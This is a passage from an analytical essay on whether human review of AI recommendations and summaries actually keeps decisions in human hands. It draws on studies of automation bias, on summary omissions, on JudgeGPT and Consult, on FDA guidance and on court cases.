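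The court hasn't settled the matter. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge left it for later in the case but ordered the company to produce documents about whether anyone designed the tool "to supplant physician decision-making" and how the company evaluated the staff who recommend care. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the tool. Like the nursery agency's comparison, this one looks at results with and without the tool, but it is weaker because a new company and its procedures arrived at the same time. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as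 a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Experiments with older systems

Before language models, most experiments tested numerical scores, and their results were less alarming than the figures from Poland. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three studies, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they may follow both too readily.

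The second study also found *selective adherence*, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm and wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. The finding about algorithms and experts, by contrast, held up in all three studies.

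A risk score can also change how people weigh their aims. Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government home improvement loans. The risk scores improved their predictions, but also led them to give risk more weight relative to other aims. For loans, this shift reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Ji observes that outputs like these can alter how a person weighs evidence while leaving her formally in charge. Neither of the nursery agency's tests would show why an official's decision changed, because a count of changed outcomes doesn't distinguish an official who learned something about the nursery from one who became more cautious.

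Real judges may be harder to influence. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment for a defendant. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Generalising from one county would be risky, but the trial is evidence that a risk score does not always decide the case.

### Doctors with AI advice

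Many of the newer experiments involve doctors, who are a reasonable comparison for officials because they have training, authority and something to lose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with simulated ratings, presented as suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

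Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with wrong outputs.

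In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a language model with almost exactly the design that the nursery agency needs. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in consultations chosen at random.

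When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), because some cases mislead both people and AI. The 57% therefore overstates how often the AI misled doctors. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, with a plausible range from about 3 points lower to 37 points higher among doctors who could see the suggestion.

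The assistant's suggestions, right and wrong together, matched the doctor's first diagnosis in 73% of consultations when the doctor could see them and 55% when they were hidden. By the method of the first test, the assistant therefore changed roughly 18 outcomes in 100. On balance it helped, since doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, after adjustment. The gain came mostly from hard cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter. The study was small, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

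Other studies have found both overreliance and underreliance on AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors using a language model showed significant automation bias. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, 25 of them with a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model must have ignored good advice or failed to draw it out, and an observer could mistake either for good independent judgment.

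A trial in real clinics found no detectable influence of AI assessments on doctors' decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who received a language model's assessment of a patient with notes by doctors who didn't. If the first group had simply adopted the model's assessments, a statistical classifier should have been able to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it can't rule out that the assessments changed the treatment of a few patients without changing the overall pattern.

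The result probably differs from the mammogram study's partly because these doctors had a patient in front of them. They could ask a question and get an answer that the AI hadn't selected or summarised. The radiologists could look at the image, but each had only one image and one suggested rating. The nursery official, who read a two-page summary and never met the applicant, was in a worse position than either group.

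### Judges who write their own prompts

Judges who use a chatbot decide what to ask it, so they can choose how much of the decision to keep for themselves. The largest experiment on this took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got the assistant and training in using it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

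In nearly 60% of the logged prompts, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they delegated substantial work, for example by asking the model what the right decision was or having it write reasons or an order with little input.

That last fifth is the most direct evidence so far of office-holders delegating the weighing to a language model. By week 40, judges with the targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, so a fifth would be about 40 each. But a prompt shows only what a judge requested. She may have rejected the answer, or asked for it to check a view she already held. The study doesn't report how often judges departed from the model's proposals.

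Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, about 6% more at the median level of exposure, and appeals per case didn't rise. The lack of extra appeals is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether the model influenced outcomes. A litigant who doesn't know that an AI system suggested the result has no special reason to appeal, and it will be years before higher courts have ruled on many of these cases. The judges' opinions contained more text that a detector classified as AI-generated, but their quality didn't clearly decline.

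Federal judges in the United States report much more cautious use. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% say they use AI for legal research, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". These answers are hard to take literally, because a judge who asks AI which precedents apply and then follows them has let it inform her decision, even if she reports using it only for legal research.

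People generally believe they still make the decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee family doctors in Germany, one participant said of AI answers, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Most participants agreed that the doctor decides, but three recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by an output. Although interviews are a good way to learn what people think their job is, they are a poor way to measure influence, because someone who has absorbed a suggestion may sincerely regard it as her own idea.

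People can also think highly of AI advice without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the final donations didn't differ between the groups. Perhaps people already know how generous they want to be, whereas an official starts a new file knowing nothing about the applicant. Either way, an agency can't learn how much a system influences its staff by asking how much they trust it.

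### Forming a view first

Colorado's early draft rules would have let a company point to a view the reviewer recorded before seeing the output. Such a record reveals the output's influence on the reviewer but only partly protects against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an answer and stated their confidence in it, then received advice from a language model. When they got no feedback on whether the advice was right, they changed 89% of their low-confidence answers and 44% of their high-confidence answers.

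*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found something similar for numerical forecasts. Its 69 participants forecast how long a municipal task would take, saw advice and forecast again. When they had recommendations from two AI systems, their final forecast gave only about a third of the weight to their first. On this estimate, someone who expected a task to take 90 days and saw both systems say 120 would have revised their forecast to about 110.

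Forming a view first may still be better than starting with the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. This reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked these designs less. Together, the experiments suggest that the quality of the first view matters more than whether the reviewer has one. An official who writes "probably refuse" after a glance at the file has little confidence in that view and is likely to give way if the system disagrees, whereas one who has read the inspection reports has evidence to defend it with.

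### Learning whether the advice was right

Feedback had a clearer effect. In three of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who learned the correct answers relied less on bad advisers and more on good ones, so the result has at least been replicated within one research project. Even with feedback, people who were unsure of their first answer accepted a consistently unhelpful model's advice 61% of the time. The rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only among those who were already very confident.

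Officials seldom get this kind of feedback. If the nursery official wrongly refuses a licence, the nursery never opens, so she can't discover that it would have been safe. A wrongly granted licence may take years to cause trouble. An agency could fill the gap by planting errors in the AI's recommendations and telling officials the next day which ones they missed. This would train officials as well as measure how many errors they catch. It would cost little, and it seems more promising than reminding them again that AI makes mistakes.

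Training can also change how people use a system. In Pakistan, judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to check. Mehmood and colleagues think this helped judges keep control of their decisions. But these judges also used the tool far more. They sent about 212 more prompts than judges without access, while judges who had only the general course sent 25 more. The tool may therefore have had more influence on their work overall, even though their habits were better.

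### Explanations, workload and time

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations, which could give reviewers grounds for disagreeing with an AI, don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Language models may make this worse, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), because their fluent explanations make outputs seem more credible. Nobody appears to have established that they do, and *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that the studies it covers didn't test directly.

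Reviewers defer more when an output is hard to verify, so an explanation is more useful if it is easy to check. A reference to page 212 of the file, for example, should help more than a well-written paragraph about risk. JudgeGPT's footnotes link each claim to the passage of law or case law behind it, though the Pakistani trial didn't test the footnotes separately.

Heavy workloads probably increase deference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reports research finding that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to keep in mind. The Spanish doctors' recent workload made no statistically significant difference to the assistant's effect, but 13 doctors with 20 cases each are too few to settle the question, and none of them worked nearly as fast as Cigna's reviewers.

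Their consultations also took 11% longer with the assistant, because they had more to read and ask about. An agency that buys an AI system to save time should therefore expect a trade-off between speed and thorough review. If its officials start finishing files in a tenth of the time, they have probably stopped doing part of the review.

### Personal accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The study is old and involved neither officials nor language models, so its result is only suggestive. It does fit the insurance cases, where the alleged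 incentives encouraged staff to follow the system. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards on how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and UnitedHealth's staff allegedly had to stay close to the projection.

People who review recommendations also disagree about what their job is, even when no AI is involved. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 area chairs, the researchers who weigh expert reviews and recommend which papers an AI conference should accept. Some mostly deferred to the reviewers' consensus, while others argued with reviewers and championed papers they thought promising. If the nursery agency employs both types, the same recommendation may inform one official's decision and effectively decide the matter for another. An average override rate for the whole office will hide that difference.

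## Can an AI system decide by choosing what the decision-maker sees?

Most of these experiments gave people an explicit recommendation. Suppose the nursery agency drops the recommendation, so that the AI system only summarises the evidence in two pages and the official decides for herself. She might seem safe from automation bias because she has no recommendation to follow. Colorado's statutory exclusion for tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information reflects a similar assumption.

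But the official still knows only what is in the two-page summary, so she exercises her judgement only on what somebody else selected. If any sensible official would refuse the licence after reading one accurate summary but grant it after reading another accurate one, whoever chose between the summaries largely settled the outcome.

### Four ways to settle an outcome

The simplest way is to leave evidence out. Say the file contains a former employee's complaint that the nursery was short of staff, and a letter showing that the nursery had dismissed her for theft two days before she complained. A summary that mentions only the complaint contains nothing false, but the official would have to open the file to learn about the letter, and she has no particular reason to do so.

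A system can also frame the question, as it did when it replaced fitness with the chance of a breach. An official who starts from "a 4% chance of a serious breach" is already thinking about danger and may never ask whether the applicant is good at looking after children.

The options that a summary lists can also affect the decision. The nursery summary left out a six-month trial licence. An official who finds the other licences too risky may refuse them all and sincerely believe that she considered everything, even though she would have preferred the trial.

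Finally, a summary can set how much each criterion counts, for example by giving the lapsed fire certificate a paragraph and the four good references half a sentence. This is the hardest to notice because the summary includes all the facts, though it is easier to see with numbers.

### Two investments

A trustee asks an AI system to compare two investments. The system scores each from 0 to 10 on return and security, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. Investment A scores 8 for return and 4 for security, and investment B scores 6 and 7.

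| Weights (return, security) | A (8, 4) | B (6, 7) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | A |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | Tie |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |

The facts about the investments are the same in every row. A ranks first when return gets more than 60% of the weight, and B ranks first when it gets less. Financial data can't show which weights are right, because they express how much the trustee should care about return compared with security. If one grandchild must pay university fees next year and the other won't need money for a decade, more weight on security favours the first and more weight on return favours the second. So the weights partly determine how the trustee treats two people she owes loyalty to.

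A summary that reads "A is the stronger investment overall, at 6.8 to 6.3" doesn't show the scores and weights behind those totals. A language model may not use explicit weights at all and may just write that A is better "on balance", which leaves the trustee with nothing to question. She could instead ask for the scores and the weighting at which the ranking would change, such as "A is better if return matters at least one and a half times as much as security." She would then have to decide whether return matters that much.

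The scores also contain choices. If the system had scored A's security as 5 instead of 4, the two investments would tie under equal weights. A third investment that scored 7 and 6.5 would beat both A and B in every row of the table, so a trustee who never heard of it would pick the wrong investment whichever of those weights they used.

### What language models leave out

Invented facts, once the main worry about AI summaries, now seem to be rare when the better models work from a document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on research papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no inventions or distortions in 75 answers, but they did leave things out, and the larger models left out more than the smaller ones.

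*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much omissions can affect a judgement. A language model shortened 300 sections of quarterly reports, in which large American companies discuss their results, to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from the summary. The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases, far more than the 7% that changed through noise alone when the models read the full text twice.

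The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop context such as caveats and comparisons. Context made up 25% of the facts in the original reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgement brought back the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts was added. Missing context therefore explains a good part of the problem but not all of it. Telling the summarising model to keep caveats and comparisons cut the rate of changed judgements to 21.2%.

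The judges in this experiment were small language models, whereas a human analyst might notice that a summary looked thin and go back to the report. But the nursery official's two-page summary is less than 1% of the length of a 300-page file, so it has to leave out even more.

A summary can also make evidence sound stronger than it is. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. It looked for three changes: dropping a quantity ("62% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. The third change can turn an evidence synthesis into a recommendation that nobody asked for.

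Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The odds of a broad conclusion were also nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for a professional digest. But the models differed a lot, and the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. All these models are now old, so an agency should treat the study as a reason to test its own system, not as an estimate of how often that system overgeneralises.

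One possible cause is that language models rate sweeping claims as more believable than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found this pattern for claims about scientific results, with both laypeople and scientists giving lower ratings than the models.

### Whether readers choose differently

Slanted summaries matter only if they affect the people who read them. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that models' summaries changed the tone of the original text in about 26% of cases and favoured material from near its beginning in about 10%. An agency could therefore unintentionally affect a summary by putting the inspection reports before the references.

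The researchers also had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had deliberately picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive, so the average summary presumably has a much smaller effect. The models were also small or old.

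A larger experiment used ordinary summaries and found a much smaller effect. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, either on Wikipedia or in accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 for Wikipedia readers, 3.57 for readers of the standard AI summaries, and 3.67 when the researchers told the model to write from a liberal viewpoint.

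A tenth of a point is not much, but most people already have opinions about strikes, and a summary could have more influence on an official who has never heard of the applicant it describes. It is also hard to find a neutral text to compare with, because Wikipedia's editors and journalists choose what to emphasise too. However, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found in *Frame In, Frame Out* that many of the 27 models they examined framed the news more often than human-written summaries did.

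None of these studies tested officials on real files, but an agency could do so cheaply. It could take 40 old cases, give one group of officials the full files and another group the summaries, and compare their decisions. It could also give two groups different but accurate summaries of the same file. If the groups decided differently, the agency would know that the summaries had partly determined the decisions.

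### Sorting the public's replies

Governments already use AI to select and organise evidence on a large scale. When the British government consults the public about a policy, it can receive over 100,000 written replies. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to analyse them. Consult generates a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns every reply to one or more themes. A dashboard shows how common each theme is.

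Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the Consult tool on a consultation about disability benefits. Altogether 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies. In the main phase, the reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of replies. When two people reviewed the same reply, they chose identical themes only 65% of the time. The evaluation concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

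The comparison is less impressive than it looks because every reviewer saw Consult's answer first. Suppose two reviewers each leave that answer unchanged 73% of the time, independently of each other. Both will leave it unchanged in only 53% of cases (0.73 × 0.73), and in the rest they will agree only if they happen to make the same change. We should therefore expect each reviewer to agree with Consult more often than with the other reviewer, even if Consult is mediocre. A fairer test would have people choose themes without seeing the tool's answer. The Department for Transport tested a similar tool both ways.

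Reviewers added 19,047 themes to replies and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per reply. This isn't necessarily careless, since many replies were short and they spent longer on the long ones.

The mistakes made little difference to which themes ranked highest. The reviewers' corrections moved a theme by half a place on average. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, similarly found near-identical rankings in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. But the benefits evaluation excluded from its comparison any theme that fewer than 5% of replies mentioned. If 5,000 people answer a question, 249 of them could make the same point without affecting the comparison.

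Ranking themes by frequency gives every reply the same weight, which is as much a value judgement as the weights on the two investments. A consultation is not a vote, and a single reply from a kidney specialist, explaining that a new rule would accidentally exclude people on dialysis, may be worth more than 4,000 replies calling the policy unfair. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a government description of the tool, it also merges similar topics and rewords those that express approval or disapproval, so "this will make me homeless" could end up under a heading like "financial impact".

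Human analysts also group and count replies, and they usually draw their themes from only some of the replies, whereas Consult uses all of them. Officials also approve the themes and can open the original replies, though how much they do so probably depends on the time they have. Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per reply, so they presumably checked a sample. The review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

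### A judge and an arbitrator

Judges and arbitrators have a particular duty to consider both sides' evidence for themselves. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall, a British tax judge in the First-tier Tribunal, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the case documents. Eleven appellants in a dispute worth about £15 million wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over more documents. The judge ordered HMRC to search again for some of them and refused the request for the rest.

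He explained that he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and done no legal research with AI. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments was "entirely mine". He also thought the case suited AI, because both sides had put their arguments in writing and he didn't have to decide whether any witness was honest.

This seems a sensible way to use a summary. The main papers were five sets of written arguments, which a judge can read himself, and the decision discusses them in detail. But an accurate summary can leave out an important argument, and a judge who checks only that each sentence is true will miss the omission. This judge cited the principle that a fair reading of a decision must show that the judge brought independent judgement to the issues. A reader who doesn't know the case can't tell from the decision which arguments the judge never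 saw, but the losing side can, and it can appeal. The nursery applicant is worse off because she doesn't know what was in the summary.

John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, claimed that Valve, which runs the online games store Steam, had overcharged him by abusing a monopoly. An arbitrator ruled for Valve. In Morrow's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), LaPaglia's lawyer asked a federal court in California to cancel the ruling, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

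According to the petition, the hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued a 29-page ruling 15 days after the last written argument, just before his trip to the Galapagos. He had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The ruling contained claims that nobody had put in evidence, including one that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the paragraph about Roblox, and it answered that this was likely.

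None of this proves much, because people also write quickly before holidays and get facts wrong, and ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is poor evidence. The court never had to weigh this evidence. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the case in December 2025 because too little money was at stake for a federal court to hear it.

The petition's best argument was a comparison with arbitrators who had others examine a set of accounts and adopted their conclusions without looking at the receipts. The petition quoted an 1853 case as having cancelled an award for this reason. Valve replied that the case contained no such passage, and the quotation appears to come from a later summary of other cases. The comparison is still good because it concerns who examined the evidence, while most of the petition concerns who wrote the ruling. An arbitrator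 who listened for ten days, reached a view and had AI write it up from his notes would have judged the case himself, but one who wrote every word from an AI summary of the transcript might have judged much less of it.

Courts will find invented sources easier to deal with than omissions. In April 2026 a Quebec judge set aside an arbitrator's ruling because AI had made up every authority cited in its analysis, according to Simson's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (2026). Simson asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no such obvious mistakes. Omissions are especially hard to detect because they leave no false citation for the other side to look up.

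### Checking the basis

American law on medical software tries to deal with this problem before anyone uses the software. Some programs that help doctors make decisions don't count as medical devices, and so escape regulation as devices. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued in January:

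1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations. The FDA takes this to exclude software meant to replace or direct her judgement.
4. It is meant to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

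To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, and how well it did in tests. The software should also point out what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result, and the information behind a recommendation shouldn't omit anything material. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that if software fails a criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device. Failing a criterion doesn't make the software illegal.

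Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't made clear which decisions count as time-critical.

The test works well for the kind of program the FDA has in mind. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure by applying published guidelines to her diagnosis and test results. Her doctor can read the results and the guidelines and check in a few minutes whether the list follows from them, without knowing how the software works.

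A summary of 3,000 pages is different because its basis is all 3,000 pages, including the ones it doesn't mention. Reading them at two minutes a page would take 100 hours, which is more time than an official who needs a summary has. Page references let her check what the summary includes but not what it leaves out. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because the professional won't have time to check, and that reason applies here too, even if the decision isn't due for months.

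An official who reads a random sample of the file can easily miss what the summary left out. If the summary omitted ten pages that should have affected the decision, and she reads 150 pages at random (5% of the file), she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one page matters, like the letter about the employee's dismissal, her chance is 5%. Sampling is better suited to checking the system across hundreds of files, where the same kind of omission will turn up repeatedly.

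She could also compare summaries by different models. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent choose between two models' summaries by checking their disagreements against the original report. With this method, 19.5% of judgements changed, down from 31.5% but still well above the 7% that changed from rereading. Comparing summaries can't help when both models omit the same thing, and the study of cancer research found that models tended to make the same omissions.

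The person a decision affects is often best placed to spot an omission. If the agency sent the nursery applicant the two-page summary and gave her a fortnight to reply, she would ask what had happened to the letter about the dismissal. This wouldn't work where the file contains secrets, or where the decision affects 50,000 people who replied to a consultation. But for a licence it would take little effort, and it would test the summary in a way that the official alone can't. I think a reviewer can fairly claim to have checked the basis of a long summary only if someone who knows the material has had a chance to object to it, or if the reviewer has searched the file for anything that would change her mind.

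### Clerks have always filtered files

One could object that ministers have always relied on short briefings whose contents civil servants chose. The US Supreme Court accepted in the *Morgan* case that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence. Human staff can also be lazy or biased, and some steer their boss towards the answer they want. It is hard to see why an official who may rely on a clerk's two-page summary may not rely on a better one written by an AI system.

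The objection is right that filtering alone doesn't make a decision improper. An agency should also compare an AI system with the clerks it actually has, who may be tired from reading other files that day. But AI systems and clerks differ in some ways.

An AI system that leaves out relevant material can affect more files than a clerk who does the same. Suppose an agency has 20 clerks, and one of them habitually leaves out letters from former employers. She affects about 5% of the files. An AI system with the same habit affects all of them, and may affect other agencies' files too if they use the same model. Clerks also tend to make different mistakes, so an applicant whose letter is left out the first time may do better when she reapplies or when a different clerk prepares her appeal. If a single AI system prepares every file, her letter may be left out each time.

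Uniform errors are easier to find and fix, though. The agency can run 500 old files through the system, discover that it ignores these letters, and correct the problem for everyone by next week. Finding and retraining the one clerk would take much longer. So a uniform system is safer than 20 clerks if somebody tests it regularly, and more dangerous if nobody does. Tests need to look for slant as well as mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that each model pushed judgements in its own direction, with some making companies look better and others worse. An agency could easily miss this if it checked only whether each sentence was true.

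The last difference is whether the official can question the author. She can ask a clerk what he left out and why, and he may admit that he skimmed the references because he was in a hurry. He may also tell her, without being asked, that something about the complaint bothered him. She can discipline him if he misleads her, so he has a reason to be careful.

She can question an AI system too, and in some ways more thoroughly, because it can go through all 300 pages again at any hour and answer as many questions as she has. Its explanation of why it left something out is less useful, since it may be a plausible reason produced after the fact. But she can ask it for the strongest evidence for granting the licence, with page numbers, and then read those pages. If she finds the letter about the dismissal that way, it doesn't matter much why the first summary left it out.

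## Does insisting on a human decision do more harm than good?

Lawmakers hope a reviewer will act like an official who keeps questioning an AI system until she finds the letter about the dismissal. Most rules on AI recommendations either require such a reviewer or give applicants extra rights when none took part. Critics argue that these rules can backfire, because a required reviewer may make a bad system look safe, take the blame when it fails, and change right answers to wrong ones.

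### Excusing a poor system

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that, on the evidence, people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so they miss errors. The policies also do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because the promise of human review falsely appears to address the systems' problems.

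An agency often buys a system because it expects the system to do better than its staff. It then relies on people to monitor a system designed to outperform them, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop* when summarising Green's work. Green also says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when passing sentence. The court called COMPAS "merely one tool available to a court" and said that judges were free to reject parts of the assessment. That freedom protects a defendant only if the judge can tell when the score is wrong. The court also required warnings about the tool's limitations, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) later tested such warnings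 experimentally and, according to Crootof and colleagues, found that they had limited effects.

Crootof and colleagues cite a survey by Martin and Waldman, which found that people regard a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI is involved in it. An agency could therefore also make a system more acceptable to the public by adding a human reviewer's signature, even if the reviewer checks nothing.

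Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be responsible for most of the oversight, but he doesn't conclude that agencies should let the software decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular kind of decision and show evidence that its officials can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with public approval.

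The nursery agency would have to explain why software should assess anyone's fitness to care for children. It would also have to run a test like the one with 40 wrong recommendations before any real applicant depended on the result. If its officials caught only ten of the errors, the agency couldn't cite their review as a safeguard.

Defenders of human review can reply that it fails because agencies do it badly. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) want people to have real control. They would let AI handle low-risk routine work alone, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people when the risk is high.

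Reviewing only the most difficult files would at least use reviewers' time better. An agency that spends four minutes on each of 12,000 files uses 800 hours a year. That time would allow 48 minutes on each of the 1,000 most difficult files. But if the AI system picks those 1,000, it decides which applicants get a person's attention.

A legal requirement for human review also gives people a right they can enforce in court. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because the court found its human reviews to be symbolic. Without the requirement, the drivers would have had a weaker case. This is a good reason to keep it, but people can sue only after they have been harmed, and Green's tests would take place before then.

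His proposal also has practical difficulties. A supplier may replace its language model several times a year, so a test from last spring may reveal little about the current version, and an agency probably couldn't hold a public consultation on every update. A family trustee has no public to consult, but she can still ask for evidence that people in her position notice the system's mistakes, which seems the more valuable half of the proposal.

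### Blaming the nearest person

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver was at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that investigators found Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

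The driver was looking down shortly before the crash and may have been watching a video. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

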